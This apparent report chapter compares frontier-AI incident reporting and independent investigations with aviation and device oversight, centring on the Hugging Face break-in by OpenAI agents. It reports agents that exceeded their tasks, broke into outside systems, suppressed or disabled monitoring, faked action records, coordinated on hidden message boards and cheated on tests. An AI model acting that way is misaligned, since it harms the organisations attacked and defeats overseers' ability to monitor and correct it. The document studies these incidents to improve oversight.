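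Expert customers make mistakes too. *Southwest 737 Flew 44 Times Before Wind Damage Was Found* (Ewing, 2026) describes a 737 MAX whose tail was damaged in a thunderstorm. Southwest returned it to service without a storm inspection, and it later passed a maintenance test even though its rudder moved in only one direction. In its published findings, the NTSB attributed the problem to wind and missed checks. An independent investigator can clear a manufacturer as well as embarrass it, so an honest manufacturer has some reason to want one.

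Crashes are visible whatever the law or market structure, because they leave wreckage and recordings and make news worldwide. The missing alert on the MAX came to light only after a crash, because until then nobody outside Boeing and its supplier had a reason to look. The Newark incident hurt no one, but the NTSB still traced it to a bearing in a Collins gearbox. This suggests that an investigator who is free to pursue a failure can uncover much of what a disaster would have revealed, provided somebody notices the failure and reports it.

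In December 2020, Congress tried to close part of the remaining gap by requiring aircraft makers to disclose safety-critical information to the FAA or face civil penalties. The law was aimed at systems like MCAS, which act without a command from the pilot, so it may not cover an alert that fails to appear. In the 2023 text of section 21.3, the manufacturer still "determines" which failures it must report.

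## Incident reporting for frontier AI

Airlines, pilots and accident investigators can document an aircraft fault without the manufacturer's help. Outsiders can rarely do the same for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) because developers run many of these models only on their own computers.

### Several sellers, and models that nobody can buy

No single company dominated frontier AI in late 2026. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* lists the signatories of a White House safety accord that September as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Nvidia mostly sells chips, but the other five compete to build the best models. A business unhappy with one developer's model can usually switch to another's. It would have to retest its software, but that costs far less than replacing a surgical robot and retraining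 the surgeons.

Developers sometimes hold back models stronger than the ones they sell. In its lawsuit against OpenAI, *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the California Attorney General's Office alleges that the company is developing models "drastically more advanced than the models currently on the market". As a plaintiff, the office has reason to exaggerate.

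A business customer can switch AI developers, and its staff can see what an AI agent (a model that uses tools and works through many steps with little supervision) did to their own files. Neither dominance nor exclusive access therefore describes the customer's situation well. But like a county clerk with a faulty ballot scanner, the customer doesn't hear about problems other customers have had.

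A government agency can depend on a single supplier even when many companies sell AI models. If its security officials have approved only one developer's model for a classified system, the agency has no substitute there until they approve another.

From the public's position, frontier AI best fits the pattern of exclusive access, because only a developer's staff can watch its unreleased models at work. Google has no more access to OpenAI's research computers than a journalist does. A seventh or eighth developer would therefore add more closed records without opening the existing ones.

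### What three sets of rules require

California, New York and the European Union all require developers to report some incidents to officials. In the EU, the AI Act sets this duty, and a voluntary code of practice gives the details for companies that sign it.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Frontier developers | Frontier developers | Makers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" |
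| Trigger | Death or injury from tampering with a model, its theft or loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model deceiving its developer to evade controls | Critical safety incidents, with the same definition of catastrophic risk as California | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or breach of fundamental rights; the code adds serious cybersecurity breaches |
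| Deadline | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| What the public sees | Anonymous yearly totals from 2027 | Yearly reports from the new office | No duty to publish individual reports |
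| Trade secrets | State leaves them out of the totals; developers may redact them from published safety documents | Developers may redact them from published safety documents | Officials must keep them confidential |
| In force | Since January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | Since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 |

California's reporting triggers are narrow. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), loss of control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. An agent that broke into another company's servers and hurt nobody would not meet that test. It might still count under the last trigger, which the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes as a model deliberately evading its developer's safeguards. But the statute limits this trigger to deception that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, and the developer must judge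 that first.

Unlike the rules for device makers, SB 53 does not impose a general duty to report dangerous malfunctions that hurt nobody. This is a serious gap because many of the incidents AI developers have disclosed so far were near misses or computer intrusions in which no one was physically hurt.

The EU code covers break-ins better because it gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model. However, Meta declined to sign, and the Act generally excludes models that a company uses only for research and development before putting them on the market, so a break-in by an unreleased model could fall outside the Act.

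Incident reports in California must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a plain description and whether the incident involved internal use of a model, according to CounselStack, a legal research site. *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, lists the same four items for New York. Neither state asks how many times the developer had run the model, so officials will not be able to calculate incident rates from the reports.

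The California Legislature exempted incident reports from the state's public records law, so the public won't receive them, although officials may share them with the governor, lawmakers and the federal government. The arrangement resembles the FDA's hidden database of stapler malfunctions. Members of the public can file their own reports in California and New York, but they can't sue a developer for breaking New York's law. Only the state attorney general can do that, according to IRMI, an insurance publisher.

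California also requires large developers to send it assessments of catastrophic risks from internal use of their models, every three months according to the AI Safety Newsletter's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature*. This comes closest to addressing exclusive access, since it covers models that no customer has seen. But the assessments are confidential, and they describe what a developer thinks might go wrong rather than recording actual incidents.

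New York's deadline is tighter, as the law firm Wiley points out in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The state may also accept federal incident-reporting rules in place of its own, according to the law firm Davis Polk. There are no binding federal rules yet.

### Bills, pledges and deadlines in Washington

Members of Congress have proposed several bills on incident reporting for frontier AI. PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026) covers a June 2026 bill on models' dangerous capabilities. A month later, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the act would set national standards for incident reporting, outside audits and risk assessments.

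A national law could remove duties as well as add them. An earlier draft by Obernolte and the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan would have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). None of the eleven AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026), and no federal reporting duty appears to have become law by early December.

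The White House has relied on pledges. In October its new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, but no statute seems to require this, and the accompanying guidance from three federal agencies is voluntary. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes how the task force then asked Emil Michael, a senior defence official, to design a process for reporting incidents to federal officials.

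In early December the companies in the accord agreed to deadlines for their commitments. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists five of these commitments. By 31 December each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By the end of January it is to have minimum internal standards in place and aim to hold a board committee review. None of the five requires a company to tell the public about an incident, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

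### One AI incident through the device steps

An incident that Anthropic disclosed in October shows how differently the five steps from a device injury to a public report work for AI.

Anthropic was testing a model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. Hoefer recounts that when the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The department processed none of them and said nobody had compromised its systems.

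State Department staff could have noticed the incomplete applications, but these look like the work of a careless person, and connecting them to an AI model would have been nearly impossible without Anthropic's records. Because Anthropic was using its own model, there was no separate user that could have reported the problem, as a hospital can with a medical device. Anthropic told the government itself, although no one had been hurt and SB 53 probably did not require a report. The public learned of the episode about five months after the first applications. If Anthropic had not searched its records, or had not disclosed what it found, there would most likely be no public record of the episode.

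Outsiders notice some incidents first. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Hugging Face alerted OpenAI. Victims can detect an intrusion from the traces it leaves on their computers, much as passengers can feel an aircraft drop suddenly.

When an agent misbehaves entirely inside the developer's own network, only the developer can observe it. California alleges that a swarm of OpenAI's experimental agents obtained administrator-level access to critical OpenAI systems. Even the developer can miss such misbehavior. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that, according to the state, OpenAI had found its internal agents could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring.

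Incident reports also come late for the same reason. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that OpenAI rated two new incidents "critical" but did not discover or disclose them until months after they occurred. A 15-day deadline that starts at discovery does not push a company to look for incidents. Becton Dickinson's unread service records caused similar delays for infusion pumps.

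If the company stays silent, its employees are the remaining witnesses, and they can lose their jobs for speaking up. Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that OpenAI fired three safety employees for allegedly sharing confidential information with independent evaluators. OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive information and broken its trust. SB 53 protects certain employees who report concerns about catastrophic risk to the state attorney general, federal authorities or responsible colleagues, but those protections do not appear to cover disclosures to outside evaluators.

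### Runs or hours

A rate needs a denominator, and for AI even the right unit is unclear. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two developers each record 50 incidents:

| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Agent runs | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |
| Length of each run | 1 minute | 10 hours |
| Incidents per 10,000 runs | 0.5 | 50 |
| Incidents per 1,000 hours | 3 | 0.5 |

B's agents are 100 times worse than A's per run but six times better per hour. Hours are probably the fairer measure for long tasks, though an agent with internet access and stored passwords can do more damage in an hour than one confined to a text file. A developer could publish both figures. Outsiders can't estimate either one for internal models, because a developer has no reason to disclose how many agents its own researchers run.

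Outsiders who run their own tests know the total number of runs, so they can calculate how often incidents occur. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* describes a UK government institute's 122 test runs of seven models. In ten runs, or 8%, the agents took 19 actions outside the scope of the test. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions. The institute had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cybersecurity filters, so the rate in ordinary use may be very different.

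### METR's 44 incidents

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* is the most careful outside list of such incidents. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, collected 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against the user's intention. In some of them, the agents evaded limits the developer had set.

| Where the cases came from | Number | How METR chose them |
|---|---|---|
| METR's own tests of models that companies had shared | 18 | The most interesting of the cheating attempts that staff found in a quick review |
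| Safety documents that Anthropic published with its models | 21 | An AI agent searched public documents, and METR kept every incident with enough detail |
| An OpenAI blog post | 3 | Same search |
| Companies taking part in METR's risk assessment | 2 | Companies shared them anonymously |

The total doesn't measure how often agents misbehave. METR found more than 100 cheating solutions in its own tests and listed 18 cases from them. Nearly half the list comes from Anthropic's publications, which reflects the company's readiness to publish at least as much as its models' conduct. Google and Meta also gave METR their most capable internal models, according to The Decoder's *METR urges independent root-cause investigations into AI agent misbehavior*, but neither supplied any of the 24 public cases. Ranking developers by this list would penalise Anthropic for its openness, as a ranking of late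 device reports penalised Becton Dickinson for searching its files.

The list is better evidence about the kinds of misbehaviour that occur. In 25 cases the agent both went beyond its task and used some deception, and in five it took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. METR found no case in which an agent effectively disabled its monitors or erased evidence from the logs, and concluded that routine monitoring could catch all 44. But the list includes only incidents that someone caught, and METR acknowledges that it can't rule out much more severe ones that companies missed or did not report.

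METR also used an AI model, Claude Opus 4.7, to grade each incident's severity, and seven of the 44 incidents involved that model. METR published its rubric, prompts and scores, so others could repeat the grading with a different model.

### Databases and posts on X

Public databases cover a wider range of incidents, but in less detail. Anyone can submit a case to the AI Incident Database, whose editors work mainly from news reports. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that uses software to find incidents in the news. Both cover harms ranging from faked videos to car crashes, so they are useful for finding examples of a type of harm. They can include an incident involving an unreleased model only after the developer or someone harmed has disclosed it publicly. Their totals also depend on what journalists find interesting, and they have no count of uses from which to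 calculate an incident rate.

Other researchers look for user complaints. Intelligibberish's *698 Times AI Lied, Cheated, and Schemed* (2026) describes a search through 3.39 million posts on X that found 698 incidents of AI systems deceiving users, ignoring instructions or pursuing goals nobody gave them. That is about one incident per 4,900 posts, but it isn't a rate of incidents per use, because the number of posts doesn't measure how often people used the systems.

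The Loss of Control Observatory also monitors X. Its count of incidents almost doubled between June and July 2026, to more than 300, according to AInauten, an AI newsletter. As with device reports, the jump could be due to more use, a higher harm rate or a larger share of harms being reported. Increased reporting quite likely played a part, because OpenAI announced the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July, which gave users a reason to describe their own bad experiences. The researchers also judged that the incidents were becoming more severe, which is harder to explain by publicity alone.

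These collections don't share a definition or a scale, so adding them together would be a mistake. METR grades overreach and deception separately, and OpenAI decides for itself what is "critical". The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) places three incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic models at Level 2 of the institute's own scheme. Aviation investigators avoid much of this confusion by working from agreed definitions of an accident and a serious incident.

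### What California's investigators learned

OpenAI has published more than the law appears to require. In September 2026 it released six reports under its own new disclosure framework (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*), and the four October incidents followed.

At the end of September, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI for more information than it had chosen to publish (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). He sued the company on 16 November. According to the complaint, as reported in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), OpenAI had acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, and had publicly disclosed 27.

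OpenAI's public record includes 27 of the more than 80 incidents in its private tally, or less than 34%. The true share may be lower still, because the company may have missed some incidents. However, the state chose the categories, and OpenAI might consider some of the undisclosed incidents minor. Even so, this is a rare direct estimate of the share of incidents a company discloses, based on its own private tally. Outsiders studying surgical robots have had few chances to make such a comparison.

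The number of reportable incidents depends heavily on the threshold. By 30 September OpenAI had notified 100 outside organisations affected by its models' misbehaviour. *Frontier AI 'Incidents' go from a Trickle to a Flood* (Parekh, 2026) quotes an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were examining tens of thousands of episodes. Most of these may be trivial. A reporting law that used the broadest definition would overwhelm officials with spreadsheets, as happened to the FDA's stapler reviewers, while SB 53's narrow definition could leave the office with very few reports.

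The subpoena also had limits. California alleges that OpenAI responded with publicly available information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen outside communications, and refused to give details of every incident it knew about. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company had made an extensive and transparent effort since the break-in, including publishing independent reports. He also said the suit singled out OpenAI over a problem every major developer had identified. No court has ruled on either account yet.

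Bonta is suing over unfair business practices and public nuisance. He wants court orders, the surrender of profits and $2,500 per violation from each of the two OpenAI defendants. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, each defendant would owe $200,000, a small amount for a company of OpenAI's size. Counting every misled customer as a violation would produce a much larger total. The evidence matters more than the money for the public record, because a trial could make internal logs public unless the judge seals them as trade secrets.

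The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, has a broader inquiry. At the start of October, Duball mentioned reports that the agency would probably step up a probe into OpenAI and other developers. It can legally demand documents and testimony from companies.

Documents that companies hand over under such demands are generally exempt from freedom-of-information requests, so the public may learn nothing unless the FTC sues, settles or publishes a study. But the FTC can ask two competitors the same questions about the same months, including how many agent runs each made, and compare their answers with what each had told the public. California's case against one company does not allow this.

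## Independent tests and investigations of frontier AI

California's lawsuit may eventually bring OpenAI's internal logs into court. For now, outsiders who want to study an incident inside an AI developer need the developer's permission, and the developer has a lot of influence over the terms. The best example so far is the inquiry that three researchers conducted, at OpenAI's invitation, into the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face.

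### What the public knew in July

Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. It knew that an AI agent had attacked it but, according to the programmer Simon Willison, did not know which model the agent was using. On 21 July, after Hugging Face had contacted the FBI, OpenAI said that its own models were responsible. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, at least a week passed between the first misbehaviour and OpenAI's discovery that its models had carried out the attack.

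OpenAI's first account gave few details. *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who now runs a policy research centre at Georgetown University, as saying the company should share "far more details". Hugging Face published a 23-page report at the end of July. OpenAI had contributed to it but added only seven bullet points to its own post and promised more later (Fortune, 2026).

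The outside inquiry reported on 26 August, and its account differed from the earlier ones:

| | Accounts in late July | Inquiry in late August |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | About 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days | About 700 agents, out of about 1,200 that had been using a shared message board |
| Start | 9 July | Attack on 11 July, with related activity from 26 June |
| Motive | Stealing the answers to a test | Mainly finding out how the test was scored |

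Hugging Face could count the actions because they happened on its servers, but it could not see how many agents took part or what they were trying to achieve. That information was in OpenAI's transcripts, which recorded each agent's reasoning and actions. Readers of the July accounts might well have pictured one or two runaway programs, when hundreds of agents had been cooperating. The numbers in the press were still not entirely settled in September, when Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reported thousands of agents on the message board, well above the investigators' figure.

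### Six days at OpenAI

The three investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, the nonprofit that listed 44 incidents of agents misbehaving, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit. Greenblatt worked for METR under contract. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the terms in some detail.

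The investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises, over three two-day visits between 29 July and 16 August. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000. The inquiry covered seven questions, including which models took part, what the agents' reasoning was and whether they tried to hide their actions. OpenAI requested the question of whether the test itself had contributed to the misbehaviour.

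OpenAI also set the period the inquiry covered, 26 June to 13 July. It said it chose the first date because a model first gained administrator access to the agents' communication system that day, and the second because that was the date of the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face. These limits are sensible for a study of that attack, but they left out some serious events. Agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, and they kept compromising OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. The inquiry also did not cover OpenAI's safeguards, its internal investigation or its planned repairs.

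OpenAI gave the investigators about 1,300 transcripts, which it said were unredacted, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board. The investigators also questioned nine OpenAI researchers. But they could not search OpenAI's systems themselves or run the unreleased model that accounted for about 95% of the agents involved. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted that model, and that its own researchers could not use it either.

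OpenAI widened the investigators' access when they pointed out gaps. They first had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion, so the sample was a poor basis for estimating how many agents refused to join in. For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, some overlapping with the first set, selected because the agent had used the message board. These gave Wijk and colleagues an approximate total to measure against, and they reported that more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack quickly joined it. They said OpenAI's openness had greatly strengthened the report and called the exercise an excellent precedent.

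OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, apart from its general scope and terms. It withheld some numbers and background on how the main model was trained and used, and it allowed only thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, although the private version contained more than a hundred. The investigators stated that they had noted every redaction that was important to their conclusions. This is useful because it tells readers whether something important is missing, though they still have to trust the investigators about what was important.

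The inquiry does not meet the definition of independent evidence used for surgical instruments and voting machines. OpenAI did not pay the investigators, but it invited them, controlled the data and could edit what they published. METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and the investigators wrote that the risk of discouraging other developers from inviting outsiders had affected judgement calls in the drafting and redaction. They still stood by their conclusions.

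The investigators also had to rely on AI to read the evidence. Many of the 1,300 transcripts were several million tokens long, tokens being the chunks of text that a model processes. A million tokens is about 750,000 words, or 50 hours of reading, so even at that length the transcripts would take one person more than 30 working years to read. The investigators had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the analysis, although about 5% of the agents in the incident were running on the same model. They found that it made errors and sided too readily with the misbehaving agents, and they could not rule out that it had deliberately misled them.

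Albergotti (2026), in *Humans can't fight AI with AI*, noted that the inquiry had three investigators and six days. Albergotti described it as a test of the idea that people could use AI to counter rogue AI, and judged that the idea "came up short". That seems a little harsh, because the investigators could hardly have covered the material in six days without AI. But with more time and more people, they could have checked far more of the AI's work by hand.

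OpenAI published its own account, the *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, in the same week. One of its headings states that OpenAI's production guardrails would have detected the incident as unsafe. The outside investigators thought such filters would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions, but testing this was beyond their scope. They had not seen OpenAI's report before it came out, so they had not confirmed its claims.

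### The same terms in an air accident inquiry

| | OpenAI inquiry | American air accident inquiry |
|---|---|---|
| Decision to investigate | OpenAI agreed to it | The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) has a legal duty |
| Questions and dates | OpenAI set the dates and agreed the questions | The NTSB decides |
| Staff and time | Three people, six days on site, report after four weeks | A team of specialists; preliminary report after about a month, final report often after a year or more |
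| Money | No fee; about $400,000 of free model use | Public funds; companies pay for their own staff |
| Records | OpenAI collected and supplied them | Investigators take the recorders and wreckage, and can issue subpoenas |
| Interviews | Nine researchers, with OpenAI's consent | Investigators can compel testimony |
| Testing the product | The main model could not be run | Investigators can test parts, often at the maker's plant |
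| Publication | OpenAI could redact | The board decides, within legal limits on trade secrets |
| Repairs | Out of scope | The board makes recommendations, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must answer within 90 days |

Some of these differences matter less than they seem. The NTSB also depends on the manufacturer's engineers and has to protect trade secrets, although the law lets it release them for public safety after the owner has had a chance to comment. The OpenAI inquiry was also quick. Its report came out about five weeks after OpenAI admitted responsibility and was far more detailed than a preliminary accident report usually is.

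The biggest difference is whether the investigator or the company controls access. The NTSB could cut off Boeing's access to an investigation after a Boeing executive talked to reporters. OpenAI, by contrast, could have ended the investigators' access or never invited them.

The investigators at OpenAI worked from files that OpenAI had selected, whereas an airline can't quietly choose which parts of a flight recording the NTSB hears. The agents might have interfered with the files too. At least 96 of the transcripts, or about 7%, contained small tests in which agents had faked the record of an action. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, and by its own account agents had gained enough control by 19 July to alter it. The investigators thought such tampering was unlikely to have changed much, but they could not rule it out.

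Nobody could run the main model, so the investigators at OpenAI could not test, for example, whether it would still have cheated on a solvable task. In contrast, when rudder pedals stuck on a United Airlines 737, investigators chilled the suspect part and watched it seize.

### METR's proposal for root-cause investigations

METR had already proposed a more ambitious plan. According to The Decoder's summary, developers would keep systematic records of incidents, and independent researchers would lead or at least review deep investigations of the worst ones. The investigators would first establish what the agents did, under which conditions, and whether they would have done worse in other circumstances. They would then look for the cause in training, for example by checking whether particular runs had rewarded similar behaviour, and assess whether the developer's planned fixes would remove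 it.

A full investigation of the incident would take weeks or months. Investigators would need to run all the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. In the most thorough version, they would also remove parts of the training data to see whether the behaviour went away. The July inquiry did most of the first half of this work and none of the second half.

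The terms Anthropic has agreed to for an inquiry into its own incidents are closer to the proposal. According to Anthropic, METR can read transcripts from outside the incident period, employees may share confidential information with the investigators, and the work runs for eight weeks with an option to extend. No report from the inquiry appears to have come out by early December.

Developers have several reasons to resist going further, including security. A transcript of a successful break-in can teach others how to repeat it, and there is some risk that a model that has already attacked a company will do so again if it is run. Investigators could reduce both risks by working on the developer's premises, on machines with no outside connection. That seems manageable for a few trusted people, though the agents in the July incident were supposed to be isolated.

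Commercial secrecy is a harder problem. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. METR had the right to disclose the redactions, and it listed in general terms what it could not discuss.

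A British parliamentary committee then asked for the full report. White (2026) refused on Anthropic's behalf in a letter of 4 December, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, but accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day in a letter with the same title. Byrne granted that there was a case for not publishing the material, but argued that Anthropic could still show it to the committee in confidence, and asked for a copy by 11 December.

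Anthropic's reason is better than most claims of trade secrecy, because details of how to speed up AI research could intensify the race that worries the committee. But it is a reason not to publish the details, and only a weak reason to stop legislators from reading them in confidence. If Anthropic also refuses a confidential reading, Parliament will have to rely on METR's account of findings that Anthropic itself calls serious.

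Cost is a weaker objection. The computing for the July inquiry cost about $300 per transcript, which is very little for a company that can run tens of thousands of agents at once but a lot for a nonprofit. Investigators will therefore probably need either public funding or free access from the developer, and free access makes them more dependent on the developer.

Qualified evaluators are scarcer than funding for evaluations. METR investigated OpenAI's incident, is investigating Anthropic's, and reviews Anthropic's risk reports. Anthropic has also engaged SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and the consulting firm Accenture, and is talking to Hugging Face, according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). With more evaluators, each would be less afraid of losing access. A first step toward independence is Anthropic's criterion that evaluators should not hold shares in the company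 they evaluate.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), writing in a personal capacity, argued that it is premature to talk of "auditing" AI companies because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a system might try to escape human control. AI investigators have no agreed standard to check a model against, whereas accident investigators can check a part against its drawing. On this view, redactions do more harm than they appear to, because other researchers can't develop better methods from evidence they never see.

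Still, outside reviewers with limited rights have publicly disagreed with a developer. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. The terms for reviewers have also improved. Anthropic could veto the whole text of *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published in October, although it removed nothing. For the November reviews, Anthropic could only redact.

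### Tests by rivals

Because frontier AI has several developers, they can also test each other's models. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's released models and published the results that August. Each company gave the other access with some of the usual safeguards relaxed.

Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than its own models to help with dangerous requests, such as questions about drug synthesis or planning an attack, but that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 behaved as well as its own models or better in most of these tests. OpenAI found that Anthropic's Claude models were good at following the higher-ranking of two conflicting instructions but resisted users' tricks less well than OpenAI's reasoning models in some tests. Claude also declined up to 70% of questions designed to provoke false answers, which avoided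 errors but made it less useful.

Theory predicts findings like these from parties with opposed interests. But each company praised its rival as well as criticising it, and because each had agreed to be tested in return, neither had much reason to be harsh. The tests covered only models that customers could already use. Each company also knew its own models better, which could have skewed the comparison.

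Rival developers also need permission to test each other's models. In the same summer, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude but said it would keep access open for safety tests. It said OpenAI had broken terms that forbid using Claude to build competing products. A less generous company could use the same terms to stop a rival's safety tests, as Sequoia used its licence terms against the Princeton test of its voting machines.

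### Tests by governments

Government testers do not sell a competing product, and they sometimes see models before release. In late 2024 the American and British AI safety institutes tested a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release and found that they could routinely bypass its built-in safeguards. In 2025 the American institute, by then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found two previously unknown security flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent. An attacker who combined these flaws with a technique for hijacking agents could take over a user's session about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day.

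Such tests can lead to fixes before the public encounters a problem. Testers also know how many runs they made, as with the British institute's 122, so they can calculate how often a problem occurs.

But these tests depend on the developer's consent. Ruberry (2026) reports in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to the British institute in September 2026, and that some in Britain feared only Washington would review frontier models in future. In UK Parliament's *USA* (2026), a written answer of 3 December, the Foreign Office said that the institute continues to test the world's most capable models before deployment. It did not name the models. Both statements can be true, since the institute may be testing other developers' models or later ones from Anthropic.

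Government testers also have little freedom to publish. They usually share their results with the developer first, and a developer that dislikes what they publish can refuse further testing. Voting machine vendors have to return to a certification laboratory to sell in many states, but no similar rule requires AI developers to return to a government institute.

### Legal protection for outside testers

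Many people who test AI models are academics or hobbyists with ordinary accounts and no arrangement with the developer. Testing whether a model will do something dangerous often breaks the terms of use, so the company can close their accounts. Testers who get around a safeguard may also worry about laws against computer misuse or bypassing digital locks.

In March 2024 Shayne Longpre of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and colleagues proposed that developers promise not to sue people who test models in good faith and follow rules for disclosing what they find, and not to suspend their accounts. Hundreds of researchers and others signed a letter in support. Many developers already promise not to sue over good-faith research into ordinary software flaws, but their protection for research on a model's behaviour tends to be less consistent.

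American law gives testers some protection. Since 2022 the Justice Department's policy has been not to prosecute good-faith security research as computer crime, but companies can still sue researchers or close their accounts. The Librarian of Congress can also grant exemptions from copyright law, such as the one that lets researchers bypass the digital locks on voting machines. In October 2024 the Librarian refused an exemption for research on bias and other harmful output in AI models, reasoning that the researchers' main difficulty was the platforms' control over accounts, which an exemption would not change. That seems correct, so testers mostly need promises from the companies or a new law.

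OpenAI's dismissal of three safety employees suggests that staff who talk to testers also need protection. Anthropic's agreement with METR lets employees share confidential information, which removes the danger of dismissal in one investigation.

Outsiders can sometimes investigate AI agents without the developer's permission. In August 2026 Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, and the researcher Cormac Slade Byrd searched the open web for signs of rogue agents. They found more than 15,000 edits on a German-language wiki for programmers and traced them to OpenAI agents that had been using the wiki as a message board. The Next Web, citing Reuters, reports that the activity dated from May and that OpenAI officials had known about it for weeks without disclosing it. The search worked because the agents had left their messages on a public site. If the agents had used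 a private OpenAI server, legal protection for outside researchers would not have helped them find the messages.

### Which lessons carry over

The argument that dominance suppresses failure reports rests on the premise that the vendor knows more than anyone else about how its product fails. This is even more true of an unreleased AI model than of a surgical robot. But the developer may have the evidence without having looked at it. After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic searched its old test transcripts and found three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*. The two organisations it managed to reach had not noticed. Hugging Face did notice its intruder, but victims are evidently less likely to notice an intrusion than airline passengers are to notice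 their plane suddenly dropping.

The premise that vendors gain from silence also applies to AI companies. OpenAI's delay over the wiki is consistent with this. Anthropic made its disclosure nine days after OpenAI's, when one more incident would attract less attention, and carmakers' recalls cluster in the same way. But OpenAI's disclosure also gave Anthropic a good reason to look for incidents of its own, which could explain the timing innocently.

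The third premise was that a dominant vendor has no rival to expose its failures. The heart pump and airspeed probe cases suggested that a second supplier could solve this. Having rivals works fairly well for released AI models, as the 2025 tests showed, but not for unreleased ones, because rivals can't access them. The nearest substitute is for one outsider to examine several developers' internal models at once. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* did this with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which all took part voluntarily.

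Customers of an AI developer can usually leave, so the premise that they are captive mostly does not hold. Being able to leave helps less than it might, because customers cannot react to failures of a model they have never used and may never hear about.

Aviation showed that people other than the manufacturer should report failures and hold the evidence. An AI developer's research network has no independent operator like an airline, but the developer could still copy its logs, as they are written, to a store that neither the agents nor the research team can change. Tennessee's officials could show that their scanners had miscounted because the software could not alter the paper ballots. Logs kept this way would have removed most of the OpenAI investigators' doubts about tampering.

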